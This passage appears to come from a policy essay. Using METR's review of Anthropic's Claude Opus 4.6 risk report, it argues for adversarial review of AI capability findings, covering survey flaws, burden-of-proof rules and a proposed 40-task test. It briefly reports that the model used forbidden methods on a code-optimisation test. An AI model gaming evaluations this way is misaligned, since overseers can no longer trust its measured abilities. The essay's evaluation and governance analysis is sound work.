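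The record of Claude Opus 4.6 partly supports each side. In its survey, Anthropic told people which abilities it didn't expect to see, as Greenblatt would predict of staff whose task is to rule out a danger. But Anthropic's document was already called a risk report, so the name alone did little to prevent this. Because Anthropic had written out its argument, METR could see that the inference from AI research to other fields was unsupported. The explicit format seems to have helped outsiders find mistakes more than it helped insiders avoid them.

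Feakins and colleagues' remedy, careful design, can reduce the chance that a model pursues unintended goals, but it does much less to show that a model lacks an ability, especially one its developer is trying to improve. Anthropic, for example, wants Claude to be good at research, so someone still has to measure how good it is.

In a risk case, the opposite temptation is to treat every gap in the evidence as a sign of danger, as Team B did with Soviet submarines.

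### Running the finding through every step

The table compares METR's review with one that used every step of an adversarial review.

| Step | What happened in 2026 | What opposing experts and a regulator would add |
|---|---|---|
| Question | METR assessed the claims as Anthropic had worded them | An agreed list of measurable questions, such as how many week-long research tasks the model completes without help |
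| Judges | METR made the criticisms and also gave the verdict | Survey statisticians and research managers from other areas of computing, who would decide after hearing both sides |
| Opposing team | A small METR team, free to agree or disagree | A team with different reasons for doubt, including an elicitation specialist and someone who expects the finding to be right |
| Access | The survey questions and summaries of the follow-ups | All 16 forms without names, the follow-up messages, and the model with its experimental scaffold |
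| Cross-examination | Written questions to Anthropic staff | Private interviews with the five respondents and with the people who wrote the survey |
| Burden of proof | METR found the evidence inadequate but accepted the conclusion on outside evidence | A rule, set before the review, on what follows if the developer's own evidence is inadequate |
| Decision | METR expected Anthropic to correct two passages | A written answer to each point before release, and an official who decides what happens next |

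The interviews would be quick and useful. The person who never directly answered could probably have settled the matter in ten minutes. An interviewer could also ask the other four what they thought the question meant, and whether they changed their minds before or after Anthropic contacted them. If they had misread the form, the finding would look better than it does now. Interviewing some of the 11 who said "unlikely" would show whether any of them had misread it too.

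Anthropic found that the model had used forbidden methods in two parts of a code-optimisation test. A challenger should also ask whether the run that achieved the 427-fold speedup followed the rules. If it didn't, the risk case would lose one of its better points.

The burden of proof matters most here, because METR's two conclusions favour different sides. Anthropic would have lost if the rules required a developer to prove its claim with its own evidence. It would have won if the judges could use any reliable evidence, but only after the model had been on sale for months. A regulator could combine the two rules by treating a model as above the threshold until the developer or anyone else supplies adequate evidence that it is below. METR could then have run its tests before the release, and a good result would have counted in Anthropic's favour.

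Losing would have had little effect on Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 already had the security that AI R&D-4 required, and Anthropic had chosen to publish a report on the danger that the model might sabotage its work. According to the Risk Report, lower confidence in the finding would have meant only that later reports had to be more comprehensive. A regulator might therefore have decided against a full hearing on this model and worked instead on agreeing a better test for the next one.

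The question soon came up again. In August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from automated research from "very low" to "low". The investing site Webull reported that the company had become less confident that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research, because its most concrete tests had again stopped registering improvements. Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5 against a threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration", which deals with part of METR's objection. The newer models were more capable, so the higher rating does not show that the February finding was wrong. Mowshowitz noted in his *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to choose Anthropic's directors, could have asked for an outside review of the August report but had not. METR reviewed one section anyway, but a regulator should not have to count on that.

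### What argument can settle, and what needs an experiment

A careful reader with the survey form and the answers could find the miscount, the missing word, the loaded title and the overly broad lowest option. The reader could also show by argument alone that the report had no support for its step from AI research to other fields, and that ruling out full automation does not rule out a dangerous acceleration. These are faults in the reasoning whatever the model can do. Judging whether the follow-ups put pressure on anyone would take more evidence, but the messages and a few interviews would probably be enough.

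Argument cannot establish whether the model could have done the job with better tools. A direct test would give it 40 real week-long tasks from junior researchers, with several scaffolds and a generous budget. Graders would compare its work with people's work without knowing which was which. If the model completed none of the 40, the formula used for the survey would give a 95 per cent upper bound of about 7 per cent on its success rate. This would bound the model's ability, at least for tasks and tools like these.

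The score would probably be above zero. Several respondents said the model had enough raw power for this kind of work, and it had sometimes finished a week-long task in less than a day with some human help. The two sides would therefore have to agree in advance how many completed tasks amount to doing the job, and how much help is allowed. Anthropic set no such figure for its survey, saying only that it would expect "many" positive answers about a model that had crossed the threshold.

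The same test could show whether staff are good judges of the model. Beforehand, each of the 16 staff would estimate the chance that the model would complete each task. If their estimates averaged 10 per cent and the model completed 12 of the 40 tasks, or 30 per cent, their judgement that it is below the threshold should count for much less. If their estimates were close, Anthropic could rely more on a survey next time, when it might not have 40 suitable tasks ready.

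Other experiments would have to test the claim that AI research is an early proxy, by comparing models with human experts in several sciences. METR does not cover all of those fields, so other specialists would have to design the comparison. The survey's forecast poses a different problem, because nobody can test a model with tools that do not exist yet. Anthropic could repeat the 40 tasks after three months with the best scaffold then available. If the score rose sharply, Anthropic would need to leave a wider margin below the threshold for its next model.
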